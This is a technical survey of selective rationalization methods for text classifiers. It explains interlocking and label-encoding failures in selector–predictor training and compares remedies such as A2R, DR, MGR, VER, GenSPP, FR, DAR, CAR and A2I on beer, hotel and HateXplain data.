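The same researchers deliberately caused interlocking to see whether training could escape it. Beer reviews usually open by describing the beer's appearance. In the test reviews, the first sentence contains the human-marked evidence for smell only 0.5% of the time, and for palate only 0.2%. The researchers trained the predictor alone on first sentences for 10, 15 or 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They then added a new selector that chose one sentence per review, trained both networks normally, and counted how often the selector still chose the first sentence.

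They compared the basic model of Lei and colleagues with A2R (attention-to-rationale), their own remedy, which adds a second predictor.

| Task, epochs on first sentences | Basic: rationale F1 | Basic: first sentence chosen | A2R: rationale F1 | A2R: first sentence chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Smell, 15 | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| Smell, 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
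| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 83.1% | 27.7 | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

Accuracy is a weak sign that the two networks have settled on the wrong words. After 20 epochs on first sentences, the basic model's accuracy on smell was 76.8%, compared with 84.2% in ordinary training. Its rationale F1 fell much further, from 65.9 to 11.0.

In another test, the predictor started untrained, but the researchers put a comma or a full stop at the start of each training review. The mark was an easy clue but less reliable than the real evidence, because it matched the label only 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. With an 80% match, the basic model chose the first sentence in 99.9% of the smell reviews, for an F1 of 3.4, while A2R chose it in 29.8% and scored 53.2. On palate, a 75% match was enough for the basic model to choose the first sentence every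 time. At 70%, both methods still worked fairly well.

The basic model's accuracy on smell at the 80% level was 83.3%, less than a point below normal, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed the failure. This test also mixes interlocking with a second problem, the misleading link that the mark creates in the data. The first-sentence test isolates interlocking better, and developers can adapt it to any dataset where they know that some part of the text rarely contains the evidence.

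### A second predictor that reads everything

A2R relies on the difference between choosing words and weighting them. Suppose the looks sentence gets a weight of 0.9 and the smell sentence 0.1, and the predictor reads both. The predictor then keeps learning from the smell sentence even while the selector rates it low. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the loss is then convex, so its curve has a single valley and training can't get stuck at either end. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may be impossible to verify in practice.

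The weights alone would be a poor explanation, because a sentence with a low weight still reaches the predictor, and the lowest loss may occur at weights that favour the worse sentence. A2R therefore uses the selector's weights twice. An attention predictor reads the whole text, weighted. A rationale predictor reads only the highest-weighted part, with everything else masked out. The losses are

rationale predictor: L_r + λD,
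selector and attention predictor: L_a + λD,

where L_r and L_a are the two prediction losses and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, which measures how far apart the two predictions are. The selector learns through the attention predictor, but has to find weights for which the masked text leads to a similar prediction. After training, the developer discards the attention predictor, so the final prediction again comes from the selected words alone.

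In ordinary training on the beer reviews, A2R raised rationale F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate, but barely changed it on appearance. During the first seven epochs on smell and palate, the basic model picked the reviewer's overall verdict in more than 20% of reviews, which suggests mild interlocking also occurs without sabotage. The researchers set λ to 1 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked reasonably well.

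The researchers also investigated why A2R failed on palate after 20 epochs. With λ = 0, the selector learns only from the attention predictor, which in theory should not interlock, but the selector still chose the first sentence 97.3% of the time. They suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover, even with A2R. The two predictors also share most of their layers, so training on first sentences probably damaged both.

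### Slowing the predictor down

*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces DR, a method that gives the predictor a lower learning rate than the selector and leaves their architectures unchanged. This lets the selector try other words before the predictor has fully adapted to those selected early in training.

Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant K, the largest change in a predictor's output per unit of change in its input. Take the rationales z₁ and z₂ from a negative and a positive review, and suppose that the predictor's outputs are off by e₁ and e₂. The outputs then differ by 1 − e₁ − e₂, so the distance between the rationales must satisfy

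d(z₁, z₂) ≥ (1 − e₁ − e₂) / K.

If both errors are 0.1, the outputs differ by 0.8, so the rationales must be at least 0.04 apart when K = 20 and at least 0.4 apart when K = 2. In hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that human-marked passages from positive and negative reviews were much further apart than randomly chosen words. A predictor with a small K should therefore need real evidence to be accurate. A predictor that learns more slowly tends to keep K small, so the selector has to reduce the loss by finding more distinctive words.

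The theorem behind this assumes that rationales far enough apart are probably informative. That is close to what it sets out to show, and two different meaningless words can also have very different vectors. The experiments are more convincing. Limiting K directly with a standard technique improved the rationales but lowered accuracy. Lowering the predictor's learning rate improved the rationales without that loss:

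| Beer reviews | Basic: rationale F1 | DR: rationale F1 | Basic: accuracy | DR: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 73.2 | 84.5 | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| Smell | 64.9 | 77.3 | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| Palate | 61.5 | 67.4 | 85.2% | 85.7% |

DR sets the predictor's learning rate to the selector's learning rate times the share of tokens kept. If the selector keeps 15% of the tokens, the predictor's learning rate is 0.15 times the selector's. This is a rule of thumb, but the exact value seems to matter little. Ratios between 1/5 and 1/15 consistently gave better rationales than equal rates.

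### Several selectors for one predictor

Another way to keep the predictor from adapting to one bad choice is to train it on rationales from several selectors. *MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses three selectors with different random starts. Each reads the text and passes its own rationale to the same predictor, and training minimizes the average of the three losses. After training, the developer keeps only the first selector.

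The analysis treats the choice of evidence as a majority vote among the selectors, because the predictor adapts to the evidence most of them favour and the rest then follow. Suppose each selector independently has a 0.6 probability of starting on the right evidence. A single selector starts on the wrong evidence 40% of the time, while the majority is wrong 35% of the time with three selectors and 27% with nine. If the probability is only 0.4, a single selector is wrong 60% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Adding selectors therefore helps only if each one is more likely than not to start on the right evidence.

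The selectors also need to stay different long enough for the predictor to benefit, so MGR gives them learning rates of η, 2η and 3η. On palate, this produced an F1 of 66.6, compared with 57.2 when the selectors shared one rate. By the end of training, the selectors mostly agreed, and averaging all three raised F1 only to 66.9. The predictor's rate is just η/3, so some of MGR's benefit may come from slowing the predictor, which DR does without extra selectors. MGR also trains four networks instead of two.

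### Changing some of the selected words at random

*Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a selector stops exploring by comparing the masks it produced for the same texts before and after a single training step. After about 100 epochs, the masks differed by only about 4%, which is about two tokens for a text of 256 tokens with 20% selected. From then on, accuracy on the training texts kept rising, but validation accuracy and rationale quality did not.

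They also gave human-marked passages from hotel reviews to the trained predictor. In some cases, it was less accurate on these than on the words its own selector had chosen. The human-marked words presumably contained at least as much evidence, so the predictor had not learned to use them. This check is useful for any developer with a few marked texts because it requires no retraining.

Their remedy, VER (vicinal evaluation rationalization), alters the mask during training by dropping each selected token with probability p and substituting an equal number of random tokens from the rest of the text. If the selector keeps "gorgeous amber" and p is 0.3, the predictor receives both words 49% of the time. Otherwise, it might receive "gorgeous smells" or "pour stale". The predictor therefore learns something about words outside the current selection, and can make better predictions from them if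 the selector later selects them.

The system did not work at all when the researchers trained the predictor on completely random masks for 300 epochs, then froze it and trained a selector for another 300. Most words in a review are not evidence for the label, so random masks contain mostly noise.

With p = 0.3, VER raised F1 from 66.5 to 72.0 on appearance and from 51.2 to 59.9 on palate. F1 on smell rose from 65.8 to 70.0, but the basic model's results there had a standard deviation of 10.4, so that gain is uncertain. Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for swapping in words from outside the text, because the selector can get credit for words it did not choose. The same objection seems to apply to their own swaps, although these leave most of the selected words in place.

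### How the remedies do on the first-sentence test

Several of these methods have results on the hardest version of the test, which is palate after 20 epochs of training on first sentences. FR is the method in which the two networks share an encoder.

| Method | Unit selected | Palate F1, ordinary training | Palate F1, after 20 epochs on first sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | sentence | 51.0 | 0.6 |
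| A2R | sentence | 58.0 | 0.6 |
| FR | token | 67.0 | 52.9 |
| DR | token | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| MGR | token | 66.6 | 64.4 |

DR and MGR recovered almost completely. However, in the DR and MGR papers, the first-sentence results for the basic model and A2R come from the earlier paper, not from new runs with token selection. The last three methods in the table also use Gumbel-softmax, whereas the original experiment used a form of REINFORCE. Some of the recovery may therefore come from these changes rather than the remedies.

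Lowering the predictor's learning rate is the sensible first step because it changes only one setting and adds no network. VER takes only slightly more work. MGR and A2R are worth the extra computation if several runs with different random starts still settle on different parts of the text.

### GenSPP: a new predictor for every selector

All of these methods still train a selector against a predictor that has adapted to earlier choices. GenSPP, the system introduced in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2025), removes that dependence by training a new predictor from scratch to judge each candidate selector. In the two-sentence example, GenSPP would compare the losses of 1 and 2, which occur when the predictor has adapted to the selector. It would not measure the losses of 10 and 20, which keep the selector and predictor locked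 together.

GenSPP searches for a selector with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by recombining and slightly altering the best ones. Each candidate is a complete list of a selector's parameters. The procedure is:

1. Create 50 selectors with random parameters.
2. Freeze each selector, train a new predictor on its rationales for three epochs, and score the pair.
3. Draw 25 pairs of selectors, giving better ones a higher chance. Cut both parameter lists of a pair at the same random point and swap the ends, which produces two new selectors.
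4. Add a little random noise to the parameters of the 50 new selectors, and score them as in step 2.
5. From the 100 old and new selectors, keep the best 25 and draw another 25 at random, again favouring better ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 100 generations.

One run therefore trains about 5,000 predictors. The search needs no gradient for the selector, so the mask can be strictly binary and the score can take any form. Ruggeri and Signorelli base it on

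s = √[(1 − Ω)(1 − C)],

where C is the prediction loss, capped at 1, and Ω is the length and gap penalty, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A selector with C = 0 and Ω = 1 predicts perfectly but keeps far too much text. Adding the two costs would rank it equal to a selector with C = Ω = 0.5. The formula gives the first selector 0 and the second 0.5. A selector's fitness, which determines its chance of being drawn, is 1/(1 − s) apart from a small constant, so it is 2 at s = 0.5 and 10 at s = 0.9.

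The score also has a cut-off for selectors whose prediction loss is too high. The published formula gives these selectors a score of 0, the best possible value, which appears to be a misprint, so it is worth checking the released code before implementing the method.

GenSPP avoids the kind of interlocking shown in the payoff table, but it is not guaranteed to find the best selector, because the curve L\* can still have a low point at each end. The algorithm handles this by comparing selectors from many places on the curve instead of following the slope from one.

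### The HateXplain results

Ruggeri and Signorelli tested GenSPP on HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which people marked the words behind each hate-speech label. They averaged five runs per method. MCD uses an extra predictor trained on the full text. G-RAT, from Hu and Yu's *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, guides the selector with a second system based on soft attention.

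| Method | Classification F1 | Highlight F1 | Tokens kept | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR | 72.1 | 31.2 | 25.6% | 2.5 |
| MGR | 71.1 | 29.4 | 25.3% | 3.3 |
| MCD | 70.4 | 27.9 | 25.1% | 2.8 |
| G-RAT | 73.9 | 36.2 | 24.7% | 4.8 |
| GenSPP | 69.7 | 42.6 | 6.5% | about 78 |

GenSPP's highlights matched the human marks best, but its classification score was the lowest. Its highlight F1 also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.7 compared with 4.8 for MGR.

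Much of GenSPP's lead in highlight F1 comes from the difference in selection rate. People marked about 12% of the tokens on average, but the other methods had a target of 22%. When the researchers lowered that target to 10%, G-RAT's highlight F1 rose to 40.4, 2.2 points below GenSPP's, and its classification F1 was still higher than GenSPP's, at 71.3. GenSPP has no target rate, so it can keep as few words as its score allows. On HateXplain, the cut-off for the prediction loss was 0.6. Guessing evenly between two labels gives a loss of 0.69, so a selector could pass with a predictor only slightly better than guessing.

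The researchers also tested whether the methods could recover from a bad start. They trained a selector to keep a post's first token for one label and drop it for the other. When each rival method started from such a selector, FR's highlight F1 fell from 31.2 to 7.2, and G-RAT's from 36.2 to 34.3. GenSPP scored 42.8 after 150 generations, but only one of its 50 initial selectors was bad. When all 50 were slightly altered copies of the bad one, it scored 35.5 after 100 generations. That was about the same as G-RAT, but GenSPP's classification F1 was much lower (66.4 against 73.2).

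The running time is long partly because the implementation evaluates the selectors one after another, although they could run in parallel. Scaling up is a harder problem. The posts had at most 30 tokens, and each predictor had only 2,098 trainable parameters. Genetic search may be much less effective for a selector the size of BERT, which has over a hundred million parameters. Ruggeri and Signorelli also report no results on beer or hotel reviews to compare with DR or VER. They left those datasets out because they found overlap between the training and test texts, small test sets and only one set of human marks per text.

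### When the rationale is empty

GenSPP learned to select no words in non-hateful posts. This is a reasonable description of the evidence, since a post is usually non-hateful because it lacks hateful words, and no particular word shows that. A method that must keep 22% of every post has to highlight something, such as "the" or "today", which could mislead a reader more than selecting nothing would.

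But an empty rationale also shows that the selector made the decision. Every empty rationale gives the predictor the same information, except possibly the length of the post, so the words cannot affect its answer. The predictor only has to learn that an empty input means the selector has judged the post not hateful. This is the dominant selector that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

The problem is most serious when GenSPP misses a hateful post. The moderator sees no highlights and can't tell whether the selector misread an insult, overlooked it or never learned it. When the system flags a post, the moderator at least has some words to examine. A developer who needs reasons for both decisions could require at least one selected word per post, but for non-hateful posts that word might be arbitrary.

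Empty rationales can also raise the highlight score without improving the highlights that people see. Suppose there are 100 hateful posts with three marked words each, and 100 non-hateful posts with none. Two systems select the same three words in every hateful post, and two of the three are correct. The first system also selects three words in every non-hateful post, while the second selects none. If the score pools the tokens of all posts, the first system has a precision of 200/600 and an F1 of 0.44, and the second has a precision of 200/300 and an F1 of 0.67. Developers should therefore also report the score for hateful posts alone.

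The predictor might also have learned that any non-empty rationale means hate speech, in which case the particular words selected in flagged posts don't matter. To check this, a developer can take non-hateful posts, pass one or two random words from each to the trained predictor, and count how many it labels as hateful. If it flags nearly all of them, the words highlighted in real hateful posts explain its decisions no better than the words left blank.

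## When the choice of words gives away the label

Interlocked networks are stuck with a poor solution although a better one exists. Degeneration is harder to fix because a degenerate solution can score better on the objective than a good one. The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label and then keep an otherwise uninformative token to signal it. The predictor then only has to learn which token stands for which label.

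Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a selector that keeps "." in positive texts and "," in negative ones. With its punctuation, the beer review reads "the pour is a gorgeous amber, but it smells stale." Suppose the selector judges 99% of reviews correctly. With the penalty weights used earlier (λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.04), the full stop costs much less than the real evidence:

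| Selection | Probability of correct label | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous amber | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.12 | 0.225 |
| . | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.070 |

The full stop is shorter, and it predicts better because it encodes the selector's prediction from the entire review. It also meets the formal definition of sufficiency, p(y | z) = p(y | x), which only requires the rationale to predict the label as well as the full text does. Yu and colleagues describe an even simpler code, in which the selector keeps the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other. The one-word rationale is perfectly sufficient but useless as an explanation. Better optimization doesn't help, because even perfect optimization would produce the code.

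Liu and colleagues report a similar case in their paper on FR, the method with a shared encoder. In one beer review with a negative label for aroma, the standard method kept only a hyphen and still predicted the label correctly, while FR kept a passage beginning "stale cereal grains dominate".

A code can also consist of ordinary words. Yu and colleagues trained the standard method on short passages about appearance, with strict limits on how much text it could keep, and it tended to keep colour words such as "yellow". Because most of these passages begin with the beer's colour, Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks had divided the colours into a positive and a negative group. Accuracy was 76.4% with the selected words, compared with 82.3% with the full text. This case is less clear than that of the hyphen, because a beer's colour can be a real reason to like its looks.

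A label with only two values is easy to encode in the choice of words. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the 2016 system, its precision was 90.1% with the original ratings as targets and 86.1% with binary labels. They attribute the difference to the finer feedback from ratings.

### One position is enough

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so a binary label needs one bit. Choosing one position out of 100 can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Choosing ten allows about 1.7 × 10¹³ different masks, or 44 bits. A length penalty therefore can't prevent the choice of words from encoding the label, because even a one-word rationale can carry more than one bit.

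*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves this for L2X and other methods that train a selector and a predictor together. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many positions as labels, and each extra selected position adds to the penalty, then the best solution selects at most one position per input. The proof assigns a different mask to each label, and one of those masks can be empty, as with GenSPP's non-hateful posts. If the label is uncertain, the selector can use different masks for different probabilities. For example, selecting position 7 might mean "70% positive" and selecting position 8 "80% positive", regardless of which words are there.

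On images of handwritten digits, L2X kept only one of each image's 784 pixels and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that saw the whole image. One pixel's value can't distinguish ten digits, so the information had to come from its position.

To measure what the selected pixels reveal, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel had an even chance of being hidden. These masks do not depend on the image, so EVAL-X could not learn to infer the label from which pixels were hidden. When given only the single pixel L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X had an accuracy of 11.4%, about the same as guessing. Its training images almost never had all but one pixel hidden, which may also have lowered its score, but L2X failed on chest X-rays too. On that two-class task, L2X kept ten square patches, and accuracy fell from 75.0% with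 its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the selector against a predictor of this kind. Because the predictor learns only from random masks, encoding the label in the selections does not help the selector. On the digits, REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best.

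It's less clear whether this works for long reviews, since a predictor trained only on random masks was useless in the VER experiments. Images may suit the method better, because a digit or an X-ray with half its pixels missing is still fairly easy to recognize.

A second theorem concerns inputs that determine which other inputs matter, like "pour" in the beer review. The selector can use such an input to make its choice and then leave it out of the selection. Jethani and colleagues tested this with made-up data in which the sign of one number determined which of the other numbers produced the label. L2X selected that number in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X selected it every time. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant numbers than some of the other methods.

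### A definition that covers meaningful words

A selector can signal the label through obvious codes, such as full stops or single pixels, but also through its choice among sensible words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if the fact that the selector chose those words gives information about the label beyond what the words themselves give.

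Suppose that half of all reviews are positive and that nearly every review contains a full stop. Knowing that a review contains one leaves the probability of a positive label at 0.5, but knowing that the selector kept the full stop raises it to 0.99, an increase that comes entirely from the selection.

Suppose "gorgeous" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. A review that contains the word is positive with probability 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. If the selector keeps "gorgeous" only after classifying the whole review as positive, the probability that a review is positive when the word is selected might be 0.99. The word is real evidence, but the predictor is also using the selector's hidden classification. Part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.99 can be legitimate, because a good selector keeps "gorgeous" when it describes the beer and drops it when it describes the bottle.

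### Penalizing evidence left in the complement

A selector that keeps only a full stop leaves all the real evidence in the complement. Yu and colleagues use this to detect and discourage codes. They add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words left out. The selector's loss then includes the term

max(0, L_p − L_c + h),

where L_p is the predictor's loss, L_c is the complement predictor's loss, and h is a margin that the developer chooses. The term is zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h.

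Suppose h is 0.4. If the selector keeps the full stop, the predictor's loss might be 0.01, and the complement predictor, which still receives "gorgeous amber", might have a loss of 0.11. The extra term is 0.30. If the selector keeps "gorgeous amber" instead, the losses might be 0.11 and 0.65, and the extra term is zero. The complement predictor trains throughout, so the selector can't satisfy the condition by leaving out evidence that the complement predictor hasn't yet learned to use.

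Yu and colleagues tested this on beer appearance, both with an ordinary selector and with a label-aware one. The label-aware selector first runs a classifier on the full text and then chooses words with the predicted label as an extra input. The purpose is to tell the selector which label it has to justify, but this also gives it exactly the information that a code needs. These are the results with 10% of the words selected:

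| System | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.7% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary selector | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary selector, complement predictor | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Label-aware selector | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Label-aware selector, complement predictor | 86.2% | 85.7% |

A classifier that read the full reviews reached 87.6% accuracy. The label-aware selector almost matched it, but nearly a third of the words it selected were outside the passages that people had marked. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy by about one point and raised precision by 17 points. Even without the complement predictor, precision was far higher than random selection would give, so the label-aware selector was not just using its choice of words as a code for the label.

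The other sign of a code is that a classifier still does well without the selected words. On the short appearance passages, a new classifier trained on the words the label-aware selector left out scored 85.8%, compared with 87.1% on the full passages. Removing randomly chosen words instead gave 83.1%, so the label-aware selector had removed less evidence than random selection would have. When the complement predictor was included in training, accuracy without the selected words fell to 73.6%.

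Two people also read the passages with the rationales hidden and guessed the label. They were right 63.5% of the time for the ordinary selector and 58.0% of the time for the label-aware selector with a complement predictor. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the remaining text held no evidence of the label.

The penalty doesn't stop a selector from keeping the evidence and adding a code for the label. If the selector keeps "gorgeous amber" and a full stop, the complement contains nothing useful, but the predictor can still use the full stop as a code. The penalty also conflicts with brevity when a text repeats its evidence. If a reviewer praises a beer's colour in five places, a short rationale has to leave some of that praise in the complement.

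### Two selectors competing over the same words

CAR, the class-wise method of Chang and colleagues, uses two selectors for the positive label. One picks words from positive reviews, and the other picks words from negative reviews. A discriminator network receives only the picked words and estimates which kind of review they came from. Both selectors train to make the discriminator classify their words as positive, so a code for the label fails because the opposing selector can copy it. A second set of networks does the same for the negative label.

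If the first selector picks full stops, the second can pick them too, because negative reviews contain just as many, and the discriminator can do no better than an even guess. If the first selector picks "gorgeous", the second can copy it only in the 5% of negative reviews that contain the word. If the first selector picks it in 30% of positive reviews, a discriminator that sees "gorgeous" should estimate a probability of 0.86 that the first selector picked it. The first selector therefore does best with words common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones.

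Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which texts are unordered collections of words, the words occur independently within each class, and the selectors choose each word independently. The proof doesn't cover codes based on position, such as keeping the first word, because its assumptions exclude them.

With about 10% of the words selected, CAR raised F1 on beer appearance from 56.2 to 59.9 and on palate from 47.5 to 50.9. On aroma it scored 40.1, much worse than the standard method's 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest that the passages people marked for aroma often contain both praise and criticism, while CAR selects words for only one of them. It then fills its quota with words of the right sentiment about other aspects.

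CAR suits a reader who wants to see the arguments for both labels. For one positive review, it selected "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" in favour and "really light body like water" against, although the second phrase is about the feel of the beer and the task was appearance. But the user has to name the label to be supported, and CAR does not predict which one is right. *Don't be fooled* (2023), a paper on label leakage, makes the same distinction between explanations computed for a given class and those computed from the input alone. If a developer sets a selector to find positive words, the fact that a predictor then recognizes them as positive shows little about the review.

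### Tying the predictor to the full text

To prevent the predictor from learning a code, FR and DAR connect it to a network that has processed whole texts. FR makes this connection through a shared encoder.

To test FR, Liu and colleagues planted a code that gave away the label. They first trained the selector to keep the first token only in positive reviews. Once it did this correctly for a chosen share of reviews, they trained both networks as usual on the palate aspect of beer reviews. Ruggeri and Signorelli later planted a code to test GenSPP as well.

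| First token correct at the start | Standard: accuracy | Standard: rationale F1 | FR: accuracy | FR: rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 63% | 87.2% | 43.9 | 84.0% | 59.6 |
| about 66% | 83.9% | 42.7 | 81.5% | 63.4 |
| about 71% | 84.1% | 10.8 | 88.3% | 58.1 |
| about 76% | 87.6% | 8.8 | 84.8% | 51.0 |

In the last row, the standard method is more accurate than FR, although its rationales have almost nothing to do with palate. FR's F1 was 67.0 in ordinary training, so the planted code hurt FR too, but far less than it hurt the standard method.

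Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, propose DAR, which uses a separate full-text classifier. The developer trains this classifier first and then freezes it. During the main training, the selector has to find words from which both the predictor and the frozen classifier t can predict the label:

loss = −ln f(y | z) − ln t(y | z) + Ω(m).

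When the selector picks the full stop, the predictor might give the correct label a probability of 0.99, but t has never learned the code and might give it 0.5, so the two losses add up to 0.70. When the selector picks "gorgeous amber", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a total loss of 0.33. Because t is frozen, it can't adapt to the selector's choices, unlike the complement predictor or the second predictor in A2R.

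In the same paper, Liu and colleagues tested the standard method by giving full hotel reviews to predictors that did well on their own rationales. The cleanliness predictor labelled every review negative, and the service predictor recognized only 1% of the positive reviews. The greater length of full reviews is probably not the main reason for these failures, because DAR's predictor also trained only on snippets and did well on full reviews in most cases.

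On the hotel reviews, DAR's F1 scores were 56.0 for location, 48.4 for service and 39.5 for cleanliness, compared with 48.6, 39.1 and 33.0 for the standard method. The difference was much larger with BERT. On beer appearance, DAR had an F1 of 72.8 compared with 20.5 for the standard method, although its accuracy was lower, at 89.9% compared with 92.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that large pretrained networks are better at detecting small irregularities in the selected words, which would make codes easier to learn.

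DAR is limited by its frozen classifier, which was trained on whole reviews but is used on fragments. A selector could find fragments that happen to trigger the right answer. If the classifier learned to use misleading words already in the data, DAR will favour those words too.

### What 95% accuracy on arbitrary words shows

According to Liu and colleagues in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector itself creates links between words and labels, which the attack method A2I is meant to remove. Suppose that full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, but an untrained selector happens to keep them in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. The predictor then learns that a full stop makes a positive label slightly more likely. This rewards the selector for keeping more full stops in positive reviews, and the link grows. In their notation, P(Y | Z)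 = P(Y) holds for the full stop in the data, but P(Y | Z, g) depends on the selector g and can be quite different.

Their main experiment used beer reviews labeled for aroma. They trained a selector on the length and gap penalties alone, so that it kept an arbitrary 10% of each review, and then trained a predictor on the selected words. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a full-text classifier. When they gave the same selections to the full-text classifier, it scored only about 58%. They conclude that the predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label.

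But the 95% did not hold on the validation reviews, which suggests ordinary overfitting. The selector in this experiment never received any feedback about labels, so nothing in its training would have led it to develop a code. A real code would also work on new reviews, as long as the selector could classify them correctly. The predictor more likely memorized its roughly 30,000 training examples. Each had around 14 selected words, and an unusual combination of that many words is often enough to identify a review.

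The 58% also probably understates how much evidence the arbitrary words contained, because the full-text classifier had not been trained on fragments. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words scored 65.7% on beer appearance, still far below 95%.

The experiment shows that a predictor can fit the training labels without real evidence. This could give a selector misleading feedback that leads it to start a code, but the experiment doesn't show a selector doing so. The FR test, which used a planted code, is better evidence of what happens once a code exists. The standard method kept its high accuracy on test reviews while its rationales became nearly worthless.

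### A2I step by step

A2I adds an attacker, which is a second selector with the opposite goal. It reads the same review and looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker only has to pick the full stop from a negative review. If the predictor relies on words like "gorgeous", the attacker will often find nothing suitable. For two labels, training repeats these steps:

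1. The selector and the attacker each choose words from the same batch of reviews.
2. The selector and predictor train as usual on the selector's words and the correct labels.
3. In the same update, the predictor also trains to give each label a probability of 0.5 on the attacker's words. The program blocks this gradient from reaching the attacker.
4. The program freezes the selector and predictor, and trains the attacker to make the predictor choose the wrong label.

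The attacker has a length penalty but no gap penalty, because meaningless patterns are often scattered through a text. The developer no longer needs the attacker after training.

Suppose the attacker picks a full stop from a negative review and the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9. The attacker's loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The predictor's extra loss is −½ ln 0.9 − ½ ln 0.1, or 1.20. The extra loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.5.

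Many reviews contain real praise and real criticism, so the attacker will sometimes find genuine evidence for the wrong label. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this harms the predictor. Let P₁ be the share of positive reviews in which the selector picks a certain positive phrase, and P₂ the share of negative reviews in which the attacker picks the same phrase. With equally many reviews of each kind, the predictor's best probability of "positive" for that phrase is

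q = (P₁ + P₂/2) / (P₁ + P₂).

If P₁ is 0.5 and P₂ is 0.1, q is 0.92. Even if the two shares are equal, q is 0.75, so the predictor still gives the right answer.

The same formula gives a less reassuring result for the full stop. If the selector picks it in every positive review and the attacker picks it in every negative one, q is again 0.75 rather than 0.5, because step 2 keeps training the predictor to treat a full stop as "positive" while step 3 trains it to treat a full stop as uninformative. A2I therefore leaves the code usable but raises its loss to −ln 0.75, or 0.29, compared with 0.09 for the phrase with q = 0.92. The selector can then lower its loss by switching to the phrase.

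The attack success rate is the share of reviews in which the attacker gets the predictor to choose the wrong label. Liu and colleagues report a very high rate for the standard method on all three beer aspects, and a rate of around 50% with A2I. Since the predictor would still choose "positive" at q = 0.75, a full-stop code would have let the attacker succeed in much more than 50% of reviews, so the selectors had apparently switched to other words.

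### Results on one random seed

| F1 on beer reviews | Standard | With A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% selected | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Appearance, 20% selected | 72.1 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Aroma, 10% selected | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Aroma, 20% selected | 49.8 | 54.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Palate, 10% selected | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Palate, 20% selected | 58.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 53.7 |

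The largest gain is 9 points, on appearance with 10% selected. All of these figures come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of datasets and selection rates makes up for this. A2I did improve F1 in every text setting they tried, including hotel reviews and BERT, so it probably has some effect. The size of any one gain is much less certain, because the standard method's F1 on smell varied by more than 9 points between runs in the VER experiments.

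Adding A2I to FR raised F1 on appearance from 26.4 to 33.6 with BERT and about 10% of the tokens selected. DAR scored 72.8 with BERT, but it selected 18.7% of the tokens, so the two results are not directly comparable.

DAR is the better first choice for a developer who already has a good full-text classifier, since it needs only one extra loss term. A2I doesn't need such a classifier and can be added to other methods. The complement penalty is worth adding when leaving out evidence would be a serious problem, for example when a reviewer has to see every reason for a decision.

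### Checking a trained system for a code

A developer should run these checks on texts that neither network saw in training. On training texts, memorization can look just like a code.

The first check is to train one classifier on the complement and another on texts with the same number of random words removed, then compare them. If the classifier trained on the complement predicts just as well, the selector is not removing the evidence. The program should delete the selected words instead of replacing them with zeros. Zeros leave gaps where the selected words were, so the classifier could predict the label from the positions of the gaps instead of from the remaining words.

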